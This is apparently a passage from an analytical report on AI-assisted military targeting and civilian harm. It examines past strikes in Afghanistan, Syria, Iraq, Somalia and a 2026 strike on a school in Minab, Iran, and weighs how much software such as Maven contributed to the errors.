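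Automation may also leave fewer people to review targets. Rozouvan reports that parts of Palantir's software can already make all the connections from sensor to weapon once a person approves a target. Company representatives told her that some European militaries are further along than others in linking sensors to weapons. In the older process, an analyst, a commander and a firing unit each handled the case, and any of them could question a target, such as twelve tankers beside a road. If the software makes those connections after a single approval, there may be no one after the first reviewer with time to question the target.

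## What past strikes on vehicles and misread sites show

Armed forces mistook civilians for fighters long before they had software to mark and rank targets. In several well-documented strikes, the imagery showed the trucks or cars accurately, but commanders misjudged the people in or near them. Later strikes involved AI to different degrees, and there is little public evidence about what it changed.

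### Two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. The trucks got stuck on a sandbank in a river about 7 km from a German base, and villagers came to take the fuel. Infrared video from US aircraft showed dozens of people around the trucks. Each person appeared only as a warm dot, so a villager with a fuel can looked much like a fighter.

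The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, also had an Afghan informant, who told his staff by phone that everyone at the river was an insurgent. Klein feared that the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs against his base. The American pilots offered several times to fly low over the river, which might have scattered the crowd, but Klein refused. He had declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which made air support easier to get, although no German troops were at the river. Shortly before 2 a.m., US jets dropped two 500-pound bombs.

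Germany later made payments for 91 people killed and 11 seriously injured. Other estimates of the dead and injured go as high as 142. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed only insurgents were there. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that their investigation had been adequate.

AI played no part, and a detector would probably not have helped, since everyone already knew there were two tankers. Klein had both video and an informant, and a second source of a different kind is usually a good safeguard. Both sources showed that there were people at the river, but the video couldn't test the informant's main claim, which was about who they were.

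### Warning the drivers of Islamic State's oil trucks

On 16 November 2015, US aircraft destroyed 116 trucks carrying oil for Islamic State near Abu Kamal in eastern Syria. The US-led coalition had little doubt about what the trucks were, because nearly 300 had gathered in the open in territory the group controlled. Its commanders assumed the drivers were probably civilians, which was one reason they had mostly avoided attacking the trucks until then. About 45 minutes before the attack, aircraft dropped leaflets telling drivers to leave their trucks and run.

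Later warnings were less successful. In 2016 the coalition fired rockets over the heads of fuel-truck drivers in Syria. Airwars (2023), a British group that monitors civilian harm, reviewed declassified US assessments and found that these shots rarely worked. Some drivers swerved and kept going. Others left their trucks but soon came back, presumably because they thought the danger had passed. In many of these cases, the fuel exploded and killed the drivers.

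These strikes also didn't involve AI, as far as the public record shows. The coalition had identified the trucks correctly, and the danger to the drivers arose after that. If a commander warned the drivers of the twelve tankers, someone would have to keep watching the trucks and be able to call off the attack when a driver returned.

### Water containers in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Three days after the bombing, US drones followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He made several stops and loaded containers of water, which the people watching mistook for explosives.

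The commander of a US strike cell approved a missile attack as Ahmadi arrived home. It killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children. Airwars quotes an official in the military's inquiry, who said that the way Ahmadi loaded the car, "carefully" and "gingerly", had contributed to the decision. The inquiry also noted that trees and a courtyard overhang had limited the view.

Many people load heavy containers carefully and make several stops in a day, so these observations fit both the bomb theory and an aid worker's errands. Eight hours of video therefore gave the analysts many more observations but little evidence for a bomb. After the strike, some personnel took a large second explosion as proof that the car had carried explosives, but officials later concluded that a propane or gas tank was the more likely cause.

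The military defended the strike at first, then admitted the mistake on 17 September after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day. An Air Force inspector general found confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief, but no violation of the law. Although Project Maven was four years old by then, no public account links it to the strike.

Airwars' review includes other cases with similar problems. In Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016, the coalition watched a building for six hours and still mistook civilians for people with weapons and tactical vests. The resulting strike killed at least seven people. In May 2017 a vehicle was struck because of its speed, and officials who reviewed the video soon recognised the two people killed as children.

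Better viewing conditions might have prevented at least one death. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, personnel saw a person dragging what they called "an unknown heavy object", which was a child. Reviewers saw that the object was a person when they replayed the video on a 62-inch television. A detector trained to mark people might have flagged the child, although nobody appears to have tested one on that video.

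We can't use these assessments to estimate how often such mistakes happen, because the military wrote them only after someone had alleged harm. But they show that people made serious errors without AI, so a fair judgement of AI has to compare it with the human record rather than with perfect review.

### A van that people had missed

The strike during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi is the clearest public case in which a detector may have contributed to deaths. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, and Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away.

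That account comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, as relayed by Shabibi. The survivor, Barakat, 35, told NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and bought coffee on the way home. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that the men were civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the result. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and nothing in Manson's account suggests that it classified the men as fighters. The commander apparently inferred a threat from the vehicle's location during a raid. If the men were farm labourers, the commander's inference was the mistake.

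Without the detection, the commander might not have noticed the vehicle, and the men might have driven home. Someone might also have spotted it a minute later and made the same decision. But if the men were fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi, Maven may have protected the raiding force. The missing review matters because whether the detection was a success or contributed to two wrongful deaths depends on who the men were.

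### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more children than any other American targeting error this century.

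Counts of the dead differ. The early counts came from Iranian officials, and a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that nobody else had confirmed them. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) includes a later count by Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives two other counts.

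| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in March | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 | Fox News |
| Arms control analyst Michael Klare, in May | Over 170 | Most of them | Klare |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 | WBOI |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Press investigation, in September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

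The later figures agree closely, although some may come from the same local records. For example, the prosecutor and Drop Site both give 120 children and 26 teachers. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, but the 168 may be an early total rather than the number of students. The US government has not published a count.

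### An outdated record and a missed note

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still listed it as military. Commercial satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

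According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

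The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared, so its age doesn't fully explain the mistake. A person who looked closely at the image, or compared it with one from before 2016, could have seen that the site had changed.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, had to finish a long list of first-day targets quickly. The Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old military classification. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the system recommended the site as a first-day target. Maven cut much of the work on such lists from the hours it took staff in past conflicts to several minutes.

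Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on a check it didn't perform.

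CENTCOM also had fewer people to notice the problem. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was optional, though it had become routine in recent years, and the officials couldn't say whether it would have caught the error.

CENTCOM also reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, a separate optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind each target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find recruits for it.

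### Whether people or AI caused the Minab error

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people, not AI, for the strike. They said the compound was probably on a target list that CENTCOM had built up over decades, which would mean analysts chose it long before language models existed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

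Klare gives AI a larger role, writing that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

These accounts are consistent if people made the original record and never corrected it, and software then selected or ranked the site from existing records. "Suggesting" a target could mean moving it up a list rather than discovering it. There is no public evidence that a detector mistook the school for a barracks or that a language model interpreted an image of it. The best-supported criticism of AI in this case is that it helped an old mistake pass through planning quickly, while some staff assumed it was checking the data.

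Much of the evidence for that criticism comes from Bloomberg. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* credits Bloomberg with the same findings and quotations that appear in the Los Angeles Times article, and both accounts rely on unnamed officials. Repetition across outlets therefore doesn't independently confirm the claims. The officials may also have reasons to blame a contractor, just as Palantir has reasons to blame the data.

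Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet for the school. This is plausible, since finding new walls at a known site is one of the easier uses of computer vision. But according to the military experts he cites, reviewers normally ask for a computer comparison only after they notice an anomaly. At Minab, the comparison itself could have revealed the anomaly, so it would have had to run automatically on every target.

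Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. No figures are available on how many errors it misses or how many false alarms it raises. If it were connected only to the official database, it would still miss the 2019 note.

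### The scale of the Iran campaign

Even a low error rate would have produced many mistaken strikes at the pace of this war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets, including more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial targets. It described all of them as legitimate military targets, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. If 1 percent of the records behind these targets were wrong, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place. The 1 percent is only an example, as no armed force has published such a rate.

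Thorough checks would have taken a large staff. If a specialist needed two hours per target to compare old and new images, search for schools and hospitals, and read earlier analysts' notes, 1,000 targets would take 250 eight-hour shifts. CENTCOM's former team of ten could have finished in 25 working days, while the one remaining member would have needed about a year.

The compound in Minab had been on record for years, so much of this work could have been done before the war. That is an advantage of fixed sites, since vehicles like the twelve tankers might drive away in an hour. The short deadline in February is therefore a weaker excuse for the error at Minab than it would be for an error in a strike on moving trucks.

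### Official findings on Minab

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By early March, a preliminary US inquiry had concluded that American forces were probably responsible, and Hegseth then announced a full investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, promised Congress transparency. The investigation had been nearly complete for several months when officials described it to reporters in September.

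The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by mid-November. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the US midterm elections at the earliest. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over its findings.

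On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). One strike was at Minab and the other hit a sports facility in Lamerd. The mission found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the Minab target and that this "went beyond negligence".

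Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission inferred from the repeated hits that the school was the "intended point of impact". That inference rules out a stray missile but fits the outdated-record explanation, since a planner who believed the building was military would also have aimed at it. The mission based its finding of intent partly on recklessness, citing statements by Trump and Hegseth that dismissed precautions against civilian harm. It asked the US for information but received no reply.

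The White House rejected the report. A spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In the remarks Zee News quotes, she did not dispute any specific fact about the school. The UN mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

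### Somalia before and after Maven

A single case can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less deadly for civilians. In a broader comparison for Airwars, published in November 2026, Shabibi counted US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes | 64 | 153 |
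| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Strikes more than doubled, deaths more than tripled, and deaths per strike rose by about 32 percent. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from the higher rate.

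An increase of 19 is too small to conclude much from. Even if each death were an independent event, chance would produce a difference in rates at least this large more than one time in five. Because a single strike can kill several people, a chance difference of this size is even more likely. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, relaying a Guardian investigation, describes a strike on the Somali town of Jamame in late 2025 that killed 12 civilians. Two strikes that deadly would account for the whole increase in the rate.

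The choice of years also matters. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* divides an earlier set of Airwars figures by president. It gives at least 134 alleged civilian deaths in 276 actions during Trump's first term, or 0.49 per action, and at least 59 in 67 actions under his two predecessors, or 0.88. On these figures, the rate fell under Trump, although most of his term came after Maven's arrival. The figures include ground operations and unconfirmed actions, so they aren't a better test, but they show how easily an apparent rise can become a fall.

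The underlying counts have changed too. Airwars (2020) raised its totals after a nine-month review of its Somalia records. Its later page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. The low end is below the 104 that Shabibi counts over only four years, so the two must use different data or different rules for what to include.

### Looser rules and missing records

US policy changed at almost the same time as the software. In March 2017 Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which let commanders strike without being nearly certain that no civilians would die, as earlier rules had required. This was nine months before Maven arrived, so part of Shabibi's "before" period already fell under the looser rules.

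US strikes in Somalia were also increasing before the software came. The US declared 19 in 2016 and about 35 in 2017, and The Intercept (2020) gives 47 for 2018 and 63 for 2019. The number fell to a total of 51 over President Biden's four years, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, even though the military was expanding its use of Maven. Decisions in Washington therefore seem to explain the number of strikes much better than the software does.

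Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation that covered 884 air operations and also linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes. An American drone pilot and strike analyst who worked in Somalia in 2018 similarly told The Intercept, in an article that the Mail & Guardian carried, that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". Weak vetting could have increased deaths per strike with or without Maven.

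Maven may not have affected many of these strikes, since analysts soon stopped using its first detectors in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Shabibi that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. The number of strikes in Somalia that used the software remains classified. If few did, most of her "after" figures describe strikes without AI.

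Official casualty counts can be wrong. In April 2018 a US strike destroyed a vehicle near El Buur, Somalia, and the military announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the military admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The Pentagon's investigation found that the strike had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). US Africa Command has accepted only six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170.

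Shabibi's figures show that reported civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, but not that Maven caused the rise. They are also evidence against any claim that the software made the campaign in Somalia visibly safer, because a large benefit should have led to fewer deaths per strike unless other changes hid it.

### Whether AI targeting lowers civilian harm

The case that AI reduces harm rests mostly on examples and analogies. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though a single crash can turn the public against them. Developers can measure a car's safety because they know when the software was driving, how far the car went and whether it hit anything. Armies haven't published comparable records of strikes with and without AI.

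Maven later detected a shepherd whom an analyst had been slow to notice. This is a better argument for the software, because a faster warning might stop a strike. The case of the child in Ramadi is similar. But the software can also draw attention to a vehicle that nobody would otherwise have attacked, as it may have done in Barisha. Whether better detection saves civilians depends partly on whether commanders use it to find reasons to hold fire as well as to find targets.

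The two sides also sometimes measure different things. Suppose AI cut civilian deaths from 0.4 to 0.2 per strike but allowed an army to carry out 300 strikes instead of 100. Total civilian deaths would rise from 40 to 60. Supporters who call the software more precise and critics who say more civilians died would both be right. Albergotti accepts part of this argument when he warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

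More strikes might also shorten a war or destroy weapons that would have killed other civilians. Measuring that benefit would require knowing how the war would have gone with fewer strikes, which the figures from Somalia and Iran can't show.

A useful study would compare strikes with and without AI on similar targets in similar places, under the same rules, and count civilian deaths the same way for both groups. The US military's answers suggest that it may not keep the necessary records. A strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said publicly that month that Maven helped to identify targets in that night's US attacks, which hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

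The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had no way of knowing. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.
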